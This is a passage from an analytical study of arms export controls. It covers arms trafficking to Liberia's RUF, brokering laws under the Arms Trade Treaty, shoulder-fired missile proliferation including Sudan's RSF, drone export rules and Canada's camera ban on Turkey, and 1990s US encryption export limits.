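Something similar happened sixteen months later. In July 2000, according to Human Rights Watch's *No Questions Asked* (2001), Ukraine approved the export of 113 tons of ammunition, about five million cartridges, to Côte d'Ivoire. Ukraine said it had taken steps to authenticate the certificate and had sent a representative with the flight. The checks failed because Côte d'Ivoire's head of state had signed the certificate and was part of the scheme. Small Arms Survey's *Targeting Ammunition* (2007) reports that another plane took most of the cartridges on to Liberia and that they ended up with the RUF. The cargo held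 about twenty times as many rounds as the roughly 250,000 that a disarmament programme in Sierra Leone had collected in the eight months to May 2000.

The five million cartridges were worth only about 250,000 dollars, or five cents each. The UN Security Council panel put the RUF's income from diamonds at between 25 million and 125 million dollars a year. If the embargo had made the cartridges ten times as expensive, they would still have cost at most a tenth of the group's annual diamond income. An armed group with that much income can afford a price increase that would ruin an ordinary buyer.

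Some brokers did not need a complicit official. A front company in Guinea supplied forged certificates in the name of Guinea's government, and several countries accepted them. Human Rights Watch blames the exporting governments for much of this. Most had little reason to check a certificate, since a check could lose them a sale, and if the weapons later turned up in a war zone, they could say the export had been legal.

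One route needed no certificate. Until December 2001, Slovak companies that repaired military equipment for foreign owners could send it back without an arms-export licence, Human Rights Watch later found. The Slovak Spectator (2001) reported that a Kyrgyz helicopter gunship under repair in Slovakia had reached Liberia in August 2000. Authorities in Slovakia, Kyrgyzstan and Moldova stopped several more helicopters in 2001, but several tonnes of parts got through.

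The RUF also got weapons without brokers, in ways that even perfect end-user checks would not have stopped. In January 2000 its fighters disarmed a Guinean unit of the UN peacekeeping force and took hundreds of rifles, 24 machine guns, several tons of ammunition and three armoured vehicles. Government soldiers also abandoned their weapons in battle, and some reportedly sold them to the rebels.

Public exposure had some effect. In November 2001 the panel's chairman told the Security Council that some airlines had moved and some trafficking operations had stopped since the investigators' visits (UN Security Council, *4405th meeting*, 2001). But new weapons were still arriving steadily, although the Council had tightened the embargo that March. UN News (2002) later reported that some 200 more tons had reached Liberia with the help of false Nigerian certificates.

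An arrest seems to have damaged the trade more than any check on paperwork. One of the brokers in the Ivorian deal had used certificates in the Ivorian leader's name to buy about a million dollars' worth of weapons. The scheme collapsed when police in Italy arrested the broker, and everything except the 250,000 dollars' worth of cartridges went into storage. The stored weapons, about three-quarters of the order by value, had not reached Liberia when Human Rights Watch wrote, but nobody could say where they were or who might buy them next.

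### Laws on brokering

Governments then tried to make brokers answerable to the law of the country where they work. The UN General Assembly's *The illicit trade in small arms and light weapons* (2007) records that the UN decided in December 2005 to convene a group of government experts on brokering. The experts' 2007 report contained the first agreed description of illicit brokering and urged states to punish it, according to a United Nations account of a later debate. States did not have to follow this advice.

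Article 10 of the Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, requires each party to regulate arms brokering within its jurisdiction, and suggests two methods, registration and licensing. Under registration, a government keeps a list of approved brokers and can remove bad ones. Under licensing, a broker needs written permission for each deal, so the government can refuse a particular buyer. Many or most of the 70 parties that have published initial reports on their controls use both methods, according to Giezendanner, Mensah Sackey and colleagues (2025) in *The Arms Trade Treaty*.

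The number of states with a working brokering law is uncertain. The treaty had 116 parties at the end of 2024, according to Control Arms' *Activity Report for the period January to December 2024* (2025), so the seventy public reports cover about 60% of them. Many parties still lack a comprehensive list of the weapons they control, according to Control Arms' *CSP12 Document Summaries* (2026), although that does not always mean their law has a gap. IANSA's *Regulating the Brokering of Small Arms and Light Weapons* (2024) states that most countries have had little or no regulation of brokering. If so, fewer than half of the UN's 193 members have had serious controls.

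There is no good evidence that these laws have reduced the supply of weapons to armed groups. They may have, but nobody had a baseline from before the laws. The public record is also getting worse. UNIDIR's *Arms Trade Treaty reporting on small arms transfers* (2026) warns of worrying trends in the reports that states submit. Prosecutions would also be weak evidence, for the same reason as seizure counts.

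In the Liberian deals, a brokering law could have let a licensing office in Gibraltar ask why a local company was buying missiles for Burkina Faso, and the office might have refused a licence. But it might also have accepted the same certificate that Ukraine did. Licensing officials can catch a broker who lies about the customer more easily than they can catch a customer who lies about what the weapons are for.

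The laws also have gaps where the Liberian traffickers were most active. Giezendanner and colleagues found good prospects for agreement on what counts as core brokering, but not on which "closely associated" services states should regulate. Those services usually include transport and finance, and the weapons could not have reached Liberia without the airlines. Article 10 also covers weapons but not ammunition, which the treaty handles separately and more lightly. Brokering the five million cartridges would have been covered only if a national law went further than the treaty.

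### Shoulder-fired missiles

Exporters have agreed on much stricter rules for shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, or MANPADS (man-portable air-defence systems), which let one person on the ground attack a low-flying aircraft. These missiles are especially well suited to a sales ban because they have no civilian use and are much harder to make than a rifle. Small Arms Survey's *Big Issue, Big Problem?* (2004) counted only about 15 companies and consortia producing them. The difficulty was that about 105 states already held stocks.

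The rules come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. Its members adopted guidelines on these missiles in 2000 and tightened them in 2003. Under the guidelines, exporters should sell only to governments or their authorised agents, decide on each sale individually, and exclude private brokers unless a government has specifically authorised them. A deal like the one in Burkina Faso would now be much harder to arrange through a private company, though the guidelines are political commitments that no court enforces.

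The campaign gained its momentum from an attack in November 2002, when attackers near Mombasa, Kenya, fired two shoulder-fired missiles at an Israeli airliner and missed. Investigators traced the missiles to a Bulgarian factory, which had made them in 1993, and then to a 1994 sale to Yemen. The missiles later reached Somalia, either through an arms dealer or in a consignment from Eritrea's government to a Somali faction, and then went by sea to Kenya. Because the buyer in Yemen was the government, a rule that exporters may sell only to governments would not have stopped the sale.

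Governments therefore targeted existing stocks as well. According to *Persistent Perils*, a Small Arms Survey report (Schroeder 2024), the campaign led to the disposal of tens of thousands of surplus missiles and better security at depots holding thousands more. Over a hundred countries adopted or endorsed the export guidelines.

### Counting missiles from photographs

The Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva, keeps a database of shoulder-fired missiles whose possession or transfer is illegal or of disputed legality. Each entry needs an image of the missile or part of it, and the researchers exclude anything that looks manipulated. Entries fall into two categories. Those in the first have images from sources the researchers consider more reliable, such as governments, UN investigators and journalists on the spot, or have other supporting evidence. Those in the second have images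 from unknown or less reliable sources.

This design guards against rumours, but it cannot show how many missiles armed groups have. One entry may represent a single empty tube or a dozen working missiles, and nearly half of the cases in the Middle East and North Africa involved incomplete systems. The database misses groups that hide their missiles and may record a group many times if it poses with them on social media. The spread of camera phones has probably made the problem appear to grow faster than it did.

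Between 2011 and 2021 the Survey recorded 406 reports in 32 countries and territories. Nearly three-quarters of the activity was in the Middle East and North Africa, where researchers found missiles or parts of them in half of the region's 26 states and territories between 2015 and 2023. Most were copies or versions of a Soviet design from the late 1960s, but armed groups in nine of those countries had third- or fourth-generation missiles, which are more dangerous to aircraft. Schroeder's *The Illicit Possession and Transfer of MANPADS* reports that, worldwide, at least five of the nine advanced models the Survey identified had not appeared with armed groups before 2011. More cameras could explain some of these new sightings, but not why so many of the new models are Chinese designs.

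A 2001 worldwide study by the defence publisher Jane's found that 27 armed groups reportedly or certainly had shoulder-fired missiles, and only three of them had Chinese ones. Two decades later, Schroeder found Chinese designs with 14 groups in the Middle East and North Africa alone, 12 of which had advanced versions. Among the advanced missiles that researchers encounter, Chinese designs are gradually replacing Soviet and Russian ones as the most common. The comparison between the two studies is rough because their methods differed. But the later study covered only one region and would normally have found fewer groups, so the rise is probably real.

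The evidence suggests that armed groups mostly get shoulder-fired missiles, directly or indirectly, from the states that imported them. Chinese exporters sold to governments, which passed the missiles on or lost them. China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but it belongs to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, which adopted its own guidelines on these missiles in 2004. The weak point seems to be how closely China tracks its missiles after the sale, more than barred buyers turning to Chinese sellers.

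No Western-made shoulder-fired missile appeared outside government control in the region between 2015 and 2023. Schroeder takes this as a sign that Western export controls and stockpile security remain strong. This absence is probably the best evidence that controls on this weapon can work, though Western producers also have an easier task if their customers are richer and less likely to collapse. Some of that advantage comes from export control, since licensing offices mainly decide which customers can buy.

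### The missiles in Sudan

The most striking recent case is Sudan, where the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, have been fighting the army since April 2023. *Arsenal Upgrades* (Schroeder, June 2026) identified images of RSF fighters with at least eight models of shoulder-fired missile, five of them advanced. No other armed group in the region has a documented collection that large, and Lebanon's Hezbollah is the only other one known to have more than four models. One of the RSF's missiles was the FN-16, a recent Chinese model that had never been seen outside government control.

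As of August 2023, Jane's knew of only three countries that had imported the FN-16. Schroeder concludes that the RSF very likely got it from a state or with a state's help. This inference is reasonable because a missile owned by so few armies seldom turns up in ordinary arms markets, but it does not identify the state. UN investigators said there were credible allegations that the United Arab Emirates had sent the RSF weapons, including anti-aircraft missiles, through Chad. The Emirates have repeatedly denied arming the RSF. American officials and news reports also pointed to the Russian Wagner Group, whose leader at the time denied it. Schroeder could not confirm any of these accounts because none included pictures of the missiles or copies of shipping documents.

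The RSF also took missiles from the Sudanese army. In July 2023 its fighters filmed a depot in Khartoum that held hundreds of crates of munitions, including several missile tubes. This is the only case where Schroeder could definitively trace the RSF's missiles to government stores. No launch mechanisms or batteries were visible, so the tubes may have been unusable. Another video shows missiles that the RSF reportedly captured from the army in late 2025.

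### Gifts, looting and capture

Foreign governments are the main source of advanced missiles for armed groups in the region, and a sales ban does little to stop governments from giving missiles away. Schroeder names Iran as the supplier with the widest geographical reach. Governments were arming such groups before the guidelines existed. In the 1980s the United States gave Afghan fighters about 1,000 Stinger missiles, then among the newest in the American arsenal. Between 200 and 600 never came back, and 16 to 30 reached Iran.

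Looting can release more missiles at once than any sponsor would hand over. After Saddam Hussein fell in 2003, estimates of the number at large in Iraq ranged from 1,500 to 5,000. Looting can also make missiles cheap. In lawful sales at around that time, Mexico paid roughly 43,000 dollars per system and Malaysia about 128,000 for a Pakistani model. In Iraq, coalition forces were offering 500 dollars for each one handed in. A bounty is not a market price, but the coalition presumably expected some holders to accept it. A ban pushes illegal prices above lawful ones, but when an army collapses, illegal prices may fall far below them.

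Fighters also capture missiles in battle, usually a few at a time. Counts of looted and captured missiles overstate how useful they are. Syrian rebels told a journalist that dozens of theirs did not work or failed in use, including some from foreign suppliers. Rebels in Darfur got little use out of a batch of Russian-designed missiles because the group that gave them the weapons never trained them. Age is a less reliable obstacle, since groups in Gaza and Iraq have successfully fired missiles that were decades old.

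### Fewer attacks, better missiles

Shoulder-fired missiles have killed more than 1,000 people in civilian aircraft since 1970. Estimates in the Small Arms Survey's 2004 study range from 29 to 40 civilian planes hit between 1975 and 1992. As of June 2026, Schroeder counted 18 years without a successful attack on a civilian aircraft. The two periods are about the same length, and a fall from about 30 hits to none is far too large to be due to chance.

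The controls probably explain some of the sharp fall in attacks, but it is hard to say how much. The fall coincided with the campaign to secure and destroy stocks, yet in some places attacks had stopped long before. In Sudan, rebels shot down several civilian planes in the 1980s, killing 77 people, and the last successful attack there was in 1989. Many of the early attacks took place in wars that have since ended. Airlines may also be quicker to avoid war zones, and a group with a foreign sponsor has reason not to embarrass it by destroying an airliner.

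A better sign that the sales ban works is that advanced missiles are rare among unauthorised buyers outside the Middle East and North Africa, even rich ones such as drug cartels. A cartel can afford the lawful price many times over, but it usually has no friendly government or collapsing army nearby, and without one, money does not seem to get it many missiles. The missiles that do leak also tend to stay in the region where they first escaped.

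When armed groups get advanced models, a control other than the ban on commercial sale has failed. A government can hand over missiles or abandon a depot without any breach of the ban, and the groups get better weapons as the armies around them modernise. The ban may still delay the spread. The FN-6, the FN-16's predecessor, dates from the late 1990s, and the first images of it with an armed group appeared in 2013. The Stinger reached Afghan fighters within about five years of entering mass production, because a government wanted them to have it. Two cases cannot establish a typical delay, but they suggest that states' decisions matter more than the age of the design.

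Schroeder's proposed remedies mostly target the governments that buy the missiles. Exporters could inspect each customer's stock by serial number every year and require customers to get rid of old missiles before new ones arrive. They could also sell unstable countries vehicle-mounted launchers, which are harder to steal and hide. Schroeder argues that full use of such controls would have prevented or limited most of the recent leaks in the region. That seems right for looting, and annual inspections would at least make it easier to discover a government's secret gift of missiles to an armed group.

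Exporters would still have to act on what the inspections found, and there is little sign of that in Sudan. In 2024 Schroeder asked the US State Department about efforts to stop the missiles reaching the war. The department replied that it knew of no such effort by the outside powers backing the two sides, apart from the Security Council's renewal of its arms embargo.

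## Armed drones and their targeting cameras

The main buyers of large armed drones are governments, which can get around a sales ban in ways few rebel groups can. They can buy from a country that never joined the ban, or pay their own industry to make the drones or parts. When the United States refused to sell armed drones to several Middle Eastern partners, they bought Chinese ones. When Canada stopped selling Turkey the cameras that aim its drones' missiles, Turkey switched to a Turkish-made one.

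### Why missile rules covered drones

The American refusals go back to an agreement about nuclear missiles. In April 1987 the G7 countries announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which they had negotiated in secret. Its 35 current members apply the same guidelines to their own exports. Membership is voluntary, and Alberque and Wright (2021) note in *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* that there are no inspections and no penalties for a state that ignores the rules.

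The guidelines are strictest for Category I, which includes any complete rocket or drone that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. Members promise a "strong presumption to deny" such exports, whatever the buyer wants them for. Governments have more discretion over Category II, which covers supporting equipment and technology. The negotiators based the thresholds on the Soviet Scud missile, whose performance they took to be about the minimum for delivering a nuclear warhead.

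Treating drones as missiles made some sense in the 1980s. Most drones then were either one-way targets for testing missile accuracy or short-range scouts, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Drones aren't missiles, so don't regulate them like they are* (2017). In 1992 the members extended the regime to every unmanned means of delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A modern drone can stay up for a day, fire its missiles and land again, so it is much more like an aircraft than a missile. But the rules exempt only aircraft with a pilot on board, so American officials had to presume against selling a large drone even when they could sell the same customer a fighter jet.

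Clingendael's *The MTCR at 30* (2017) calls the regime's record on missiles mixed. The Bulletin article concludes that the regime effectively slowed the spread of long-range ballistic missiles but had trouble containing cruise missiles. Alberque and Wright credit it with helping to stop Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were developing together, and with slowing programmes in India and South Korea. They add that diplomatic and economic pressure also contributed, and that a state willing to bear the costs of advanced missiles will probably get them eventually. Three states had cruise missiles in 1987, and 23 states and one armed group had them by 2021.

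The spread of ballistic missiles may have been easier to slow because they need things few countries could make, such as large rocket motors and heat-resistant materials for re-entry. A drone that flies at the speed of a light aircraft needs neither, so more countries could sell them.

### Buyers the United States turned away

Before 2011 only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones, according to *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020). Eighteen more countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019, and eleven of those bought them from China. The United States exported armed drones only to France in those years.

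China is not a member of the MTCR, but it says that it follows the guidelines and that its export models fall just below Category I. Horowitz and colleagues report that Jordan, Iraq, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia bought Chinese armed drones after Washington refused their requests for American ones. Israel, also outside the regime, sold armed drones to India, according to a 2018 article by Horowitz and Schwartz on the political science site Good Authority.

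By 2019, 21 countries had armed drones. By a rough estimate, at least ten would have had them without Chinese sales, and probably a few more, since some of China's customers would have found another seller. China's exports may therefore have nearly doubled the number of countries with armed drones.

Demand was growing too, partly because other governments had watched the United States use armed drones for a decade. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), a statistical study of the years 1994 to 2019, found that until 2010, whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference to its chances of getting armed drones. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely both to seek them and to get them, a change the study attributes to China's arrival as an exporter. In a 2020 article, the same researchers calculate that non-democracies were more than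 eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones in this period. Rising demand alone does not easily explain this change, because a general surge of interest in drones should have drawn in democracies as well.

So American restraint may have hurt friendly democracies more than it hurt the governments that most worried American officials. The United States also gave up some control over how buyers used the weapons. Its export policy required customers to obey international law, and it could cut off spare parts and ammunition if they didn't. Even France at one point needed American permission to deploy armed Reaper drones. China imposed fewer conditions. Einhorn, Liu and colleagues (2021) reported in *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You* that the Emirates, for example, used Chinese drones in Libya's civil war.

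The refusals did have some effect on the quality of the drones governments could buy. American armed drones were technically superior to the Chinese models that dominated the export market, according to the Takshashila Institution's *The Sky's the Limit* (2025). But an inferior armed drone may still be all a government needs to attack an enemy without modern air defences.

Some analysts still wanted to keep drones under the missile rules. Schörnig (2017), in *Preserve Past Achievements!*, warned against weakening the regime before governments had agreed on a broader replacement. His worry was reasonable, because it is hard to ask others to adopt a rule that the main exporter has dropped. But by then the rule mainly restricted sellers that were already the most cautious.

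### The United States reinterprets the rules

The United States first proposed that the MTCR let members export drones that fly no faster than 800 kilometres an hour, but the MTCR works by consensus and the proposal failed. In July 2020 the Trump administration began treating these slower drones as Category II on its own. Close allies had explicitly asked it not to, according to Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy*. Within months the administration had approved sales to Taiwan and to the Emirates, one of the buyers the United States had earlier refused.

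In September 2025 the State Department went further and announced that it would review requests for large drones much as it reviews requests for manned fighter aircraft. An official told Reuters that the aim was to make the United States the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that the change would open the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones.

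The Saudi request suggests that the earlier refusal had put the kingdom at some disadvantage, because it still wanted American armed drones in large numbers even though it already had Chinese ones. Politics may partly explain the request, since the drones could form part of a 142-billion-dollar arms deal that the two governments announced that May. The United States also kept the power to refuse individual buyers. At the time of the announcement it was still withholding large drones from Ukraine, for fear that Russia would capture the technology.

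### Canadian cameras in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh

Turkey started its own drone industry after it could not import American models, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Uncrewed military systems*. The industry's best-known product, the Bayraktar TB2, carries far too little to count as Category I under the MTCR, so Turkey could export it freely despite being a member. Baykar, the manufacturer, says it has sold the TB2 to at least 30 countries.

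For years, though, every TB2 depended on a Canadian camera turret made by L3Harris Wescam in Ontario. The turret sits under the drone's body and lets the operator watch the ground and mark a target with a laser for a missile to follow. Canada exported up to 301 million Canadian dollars' worth of these sensors to Turkey between 2017 and early 2020, according to the disarmament group Project Ploughshares in *Canada again shipping UAV sensors to Türkiye*. The figure is an upper limit because the group worked it out from customs categories.

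A UN panel found that by November 2019 Turkey had supplied at least 13 TB2s to the Libyan government in Tripoli, in breach of the UN arms embargo. Project Ploughshares identified Wescam cameras in photographs of TB2s shot down in Libya. In the *Final report* of its official review, Global Affairs Canada, the country's foreign ministry, called it "most likely" that the drones sent to Libya carried these cameras, but found too little evidence to confirm it. If they did, a licensed buyer had diverted the cameras.

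The evidence is stronger for Azerbaijan, which used TB2s against Armenian forces in the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh in autumn 2020. Canada had never permitted exports of these cameras to Azerbaijan. Armenian officials published a photograph of a serial-number tag, reportedly from a wrecked TB2. Wescam told the Canadian government that it had delivered a unit with that number in September 2020, under a permit naming the Turkish navy as the end user.

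Canada had obtained promises against this. Baykar had undertaken not to "divert, re-export or transfer" the cameras, and the review decided that it had kept its word. The review reasoned that installing a camera in a drone creates a new product, so exporting the drone does not count as re-exporting the camera. Turkey's defence procurement agency had given a similar assurance in March 2020. The review concluded that supplying the drones to Azerbaijan "could be interpreted" as inconsistent with that assurance, but it did not confirm that any diversion had taken place. It also noted that the Arms Trade Treaty's article on diversion covers complete weapons but not components. A promise not to re-export a component can therefore become much less effective once the component is built into a weapon.

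### A ban in three steps

In October 2019, after Turkish forces entered north-eastern Syria, Canada stopped issuing new permits for exports to Turkey but let companies keep shipping under existing ones. In April 2020 it relaxed this rule for military goods in exceptional circumstances. On 5 October 2020, during the fighting in Nagorno-Karabakh, it suspended the permits for targeting cameras. In April 2021 it cancelled 29 permits, and exports of the cameras to Turkey fell to zero.

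Project Ploughshares argues that the diversion to Azerbaijan would almost certainly have been impossible if Canada had kept the 2019 suspension in place. That is doubtful for the camera with the published serial number, because its permit dated from September 2019, a month before the suspension, and the suspension left existing permits valid. Wescam could therefore have delivered it either way. The argument may hold for other units, since the group's *In lifting Turkish arms embargo, Canada politicizes arms controls* describes Turkey diverting dozens of cameras.

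Bombardier Recreational Products, a Canadian company, owned the Austrian maker of an engine used in the TB2. In October 2020 it suspended engine exports to Turkey, although Austrian law did not require it to, Shephard Media reported in *Canadian export freeze on Turkey extends to UAV engines*. The TB2 kept reaching new customers, so Baykar must have had engines in stock or found them elsewhere.

### How long the replacement took

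The replacement was CATS, a camera made by Aselsan, Turkey's largest defence company. When Canada cancelled the permits in April 2021, Turkey's procurement chief, İsmail Demir, said that Turkish forces had already received TB2s with CATS on board. The Turkish columnist Bekdil (2021), in *How Turkey Bypasses Western Arms Embargoes*, treated such statements as propaganda. He wrote that CATS was unproven in combat and that foreign buyers wanted the drone with its Canadian camera. He thought Aselsan might need years to make CATS work well on the TB2, and might never manage it.

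There was good reason to doubt Demir. In September 2018 he had announced that CATS had entered the Turkish air force's inventory on another drone, the Anka-S, as C4Defence's *ASELSAN's CATS system enters Turkish inventory on Anka-S UAV* (2018) reported. More than three years later, the camera was still in flight and weapons tests on the same drone, according to Defence Turkey's *Flight Test of the CATS EO System with ANKA-S Armed UAV Completed* (2021).

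On the TB2, however, Bekdil was too pessimistic. Baykar fired a first test shot with CATS in early November 2020. In February 2022 Demir announced a delivery of TB2s with CATS to the Turkish army, The Defense Post reported. He called it a new delivery, so it may not have been the first. That December, Malian state television showed the country's new TB2s, which Military Africa identified as carrying CATS.

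| Event | Months after the first suspension (October 2019) | Months after the camera ban (October 2020) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First test shot from a TB2 with CATS | 13 | 1 |
| Demir says TB2s with CATS are already with Turkish forces | 18 | 6 |
| Demir announces a delivery to the Turkish army | 28 | 16 |
| Mali shows TB2s with CATS | 38 | 26 |

The third row probably gives the safest date for a fielded replacement, which puts the delay at a little over two years from the first suspension. The true delay may be shorter. TurDef's *ANKA to getting CATS eye*, an article about the Anka tests, mentions that five countries had already received TB2s with CATS. Even Demir's April 2021 claim may have been true, though it rests on his word.

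Turkish forces probably waited less time than that for usable cameras, because Canadian deliveries continued for most of the year after the first suspension. For probably six to sixteen months, Turkey could get neither a new Canadian camera nor a working Turkish one, but Baykar may have had enough spare units in stock to cover some or all of that period.

### Did the ban speed up the Turkish camera?

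Demir's 2018 announcement shows that Aselsan's CATS camera existed a year before Canada first suspended sales and two years before the full ban, even if it was not ready for service then. Some Turkish accounts wrongly credit the ban with the camera's existence. Bayraktar Tech, for instance, says Aselsan developed CATS after Canada suspended sales in 2020.

It is more plausible that the ban made Baykar adopt Aselsan's camera sooner. While Baykar could still buy the Canadian camera, which its customers liked, it had little reason to switch to an untested one. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkey tests indigenous UAV camera* dates the first TB2 shot with the new camera to 4 November 2020, and Daily Sabah's *Bayraktar TB2 test-fires local ammo using Turkey-made electro-optical system* puts it two days later. Both dates are about a month after the ban. Fitting a targeting camera to a drone and testing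 it almost certainly takes longer than that, so Baykar and Aselsan had probably started work earlier. The 2019 suspension may have prompted them. If so, it gave Turkey a year's warning while barely interrupting the supply.

CATS took at most sixteen months to go from a first shot on the TB2 to delivery, but on the Anka-S it was still in testing more than three years after its supposed entry into service. The ban may be one reason for the difference, but Baykar may simply work faster than the Anka's maker.

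Turkey could replace the camera quickly because it had already designed one. Turkish industry had no engine technology of its own, however, as Bekdil (2020) noted in *Canadian block on drone parts shows Turkey's defense industry still not independent*. In 2018 Turkey agreed to sell Pakistan 30 attack helicopters for 1.5 billion dollars, but the engines came from an American-British venture and needed an American export licence. By July 2021 the licence still had not come, and Bekdil doubted that it ever would. So a ban on a part can delay a sale for years if the country importing the part has to develop its own from nothing.

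### Selling to Turkey again, and buying from it

Canada removed its controls in January 2024, after the Turkish parliament approved Sweden's NATO membership. Turkey had used its vote to press other NATO countries into dropping their arms restrictions. Canada now reviews applications case by case, and asks Turkey to say when it plans to re-export Canadian military goods. Project Ploughshares objects that these safeguards existed before the ban and did not prevent the diversion.

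Sales after the ban are the best evidence about the cameras' quality. Between June 2024 and March 2025, Canada exported up to 123 million Canadian dollars' worth of them to Turkey, a rate of nearly 150 million a year, compared with roughly 95 million a year before the ban. Both figures are upper limits, and the increase partly reflects the growth of Turkey's drone industry. But Turkish companies returned to the Canadian camera even though they could now buy from several Turkish firms. This suggests that the Canadian camera was still better in some respects, that Turkish factories couldn't make enough, or that some export customers insisted on the Canadian one.

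Aselsan's next model, the ASELFLIR-500, may have narrowed the gap. Bayraktar Tech describes it as more advanced than CATS, and it was in mass production by January 2024, according to Savage and Panigrahy (2024). If Turkey caught up only with that model, the ban left it without cameras of equal quality for about three years. This delay may be an underestimate, because Wescam was still supplying cameras for several types of Turkish drone in 2026, according to the website GBP.

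The ban also cost Canada money. At the earlier rate of sales, Wescam would have sold Turkey about 300 million dollars' worth of cameras in the 39 months between October 2020 and January 2024. No evidence has emerged of new Canadian cameras reaching Turkey in those years, so the ban was largely effective if Canada's aim was to keep its own products out of new wars. It did much less to stop Turkey from arming other countries with drones, as Mali's purchase shows.

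By 2026 Canada had become a potential customer. In May, *Canada weighs buying Turkish drones it sanctioned in 2019* (Soylu, 2026) quoted an unnamed official who said that Canada was interested in Turkish surveillance drones, although the talks might come to nothing. Canada's procurement minister, Stephen Fuhr, told Defense News that drones were an obvious area for cooperation (*Canada eyes Turkey as a fellow mid-power ally in weapons development*, 2026). The talks were still at an early stage in October, according to Haberler's *Devran döndü! Türkiye'ye yaptırım uygulayan Kanada İHA'lara talip* (2026).

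Turkey was already selling armed drones before Canada cut off the cameras, and the ban covered only one component, so Canada's interest is not proof that the ban backfired by creating a competitor. Soylu's sources said Canada was interested because Ottawa no longer wanted to depend on American weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *Canada 'in need of Turkish expertise' to strengthen its defenses* reported that Prime Minister Mark Carney, visiting Turkey that October, said Canada was "more in need of Turkish expertise" than the reverse. He also said that Canada would keep its controls on arms exports. In late November, Anadolu Agency's *Türk İHA teknolojileri için Kanada'da ortaklık* reported that a Turkish drone maker and a Canadian robotics company had signed a memorandum to build Turkish-designed drones in Canada.

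## Encryption software in the 1990s

Until 2000, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption much as it restricted exports of arms. But anyone who has an encryption program can copy it for free, whereas a camera maker has to build and ship every unit it sells.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of binary digits (bits), can read it. If the method is sound, an eavesdropper can do no better than try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. American intelligence agencies read many foreign messages and did not want the senders to use long keys.

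### What American companies could export

The first purpose of the controls, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which an expert committee wrote at Congress's request, was "to delay the spread of strong cryptographic capabilities". The controls never aimed to stop that spread completely, and senior intelligence officials accepted that they would read less and less in the long run. The other purpose was to give the government influence over products. Companies had to show it a product before exporting it, so officials learned how the product worked and could press for changes.

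Encryption was an almost entirely military technology after the Second World War, and the State Department kept it on the Munitions List with weapons. A munitions licence had to specify the product and the final customer, and getting one could take months. Diffie and Landau (2000) point out in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that this poorly suited companies selling through layers of resellers, who might not know the buyers or want to name them. Diffie and Landau both worked for the computer maker Sun Microsystems and opposed the controls.

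The State Department gradually moved some products to the Commerce Department's more lenient dual-use list. Companies could export systems built only for banking with keys of any length, and from 1992 they could also export mass-market software with 40-bit keys. The National Research Council's committee found no technical basis for the 40-bit figure and thought it was probably a political compromise.

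By 1995 a 40-bit key was too short to keep a message secret. That summer a French researcher read a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser by trying keys on about 120 workstations for eight days. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same with a single $83,000 computer. It could try every 40-bit key in 15 days, but would have needed about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key.

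The table shows how the limit rose for ordinary foreign customers. It leaves out banks and the foreign offices of American companies, which got better terms. The later dates come from the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

| From | What an American company could export |
| --- | --- |
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys |
| Late 1996 | 56-bit keys, if the company agreed to develop key recovery within two years |
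| 1998 | 56-bit keys without that promise |
| January 2000 | Keys of any length, after a technical review |

Key recovery means that a third party holds a spare key, which the police can use with a court order. The government had wanted something similar since 1993, when it offered a chip with a built-in way for officials to read the traffic, but few people adopted it. The 1996 terms used the export rules as leverage for the same goal.

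### Foreign availability

Any sales ban is weaker when buyers can get the product abroad, but American law took this into account only for some goods. Officials had to consider whether foreign sellers offered something substantially equivalent when licensing a dual-use good, but not when licensing a munition.

In late 1996 the government moved commercial encryption to the dual-use list, which should have made it subject to the foreign availability test. President Clinton (1996), in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, exempted encryption from that test. He determined that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and that arguing the facts in public would expose classified information. Officials could still consider foreign availability if they chose to.

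The test would have been hard to apply anyway. The National Research Council's committee noted that licensing officials considered what foreign companies were selling on the day of the decision, while American companies worried about what their rivals would sell next. The two sides also disagreed about what counted as equivalent.

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) gives the best-known count of these products. The team, based at George Washington University, updated a database that some of them had helped build since 1993. They posted requests for information to online newsgroups and mailing lists, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. They counted any hardware or software with encryption that came from a manufacturer outside the United States, however strong or weak the encryption was.

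Hoffman and colleagues found 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. Britain had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 of the 805, about a fifth, offered ciphers stronger than the 56-bit American standard. They judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average, with good and bad examples of both, based on those they had bought or downloaded over the years.

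A coalition of companies campaigning against the controls paid for part of this work. The count still seems sound as a minimum, since anyone could check the list. It is a weaker measure of growth, because some of the increase came from better searching. Mexico's total rose from one product to six when the researchers found a single company that had existed since 1996. The count also does not measure use. A free program with ten users counts as one product, and so does an Israeli company's firewall, although that company reported 77,000 installations.

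Some of the foreign products were also weaker than they looked. The National Research Council's committee had read brochures and manuals from an earlier version of the survey and found a British product that accepted a one-character key. But the committee had no reason to think that stand-alone American security products were better on average.

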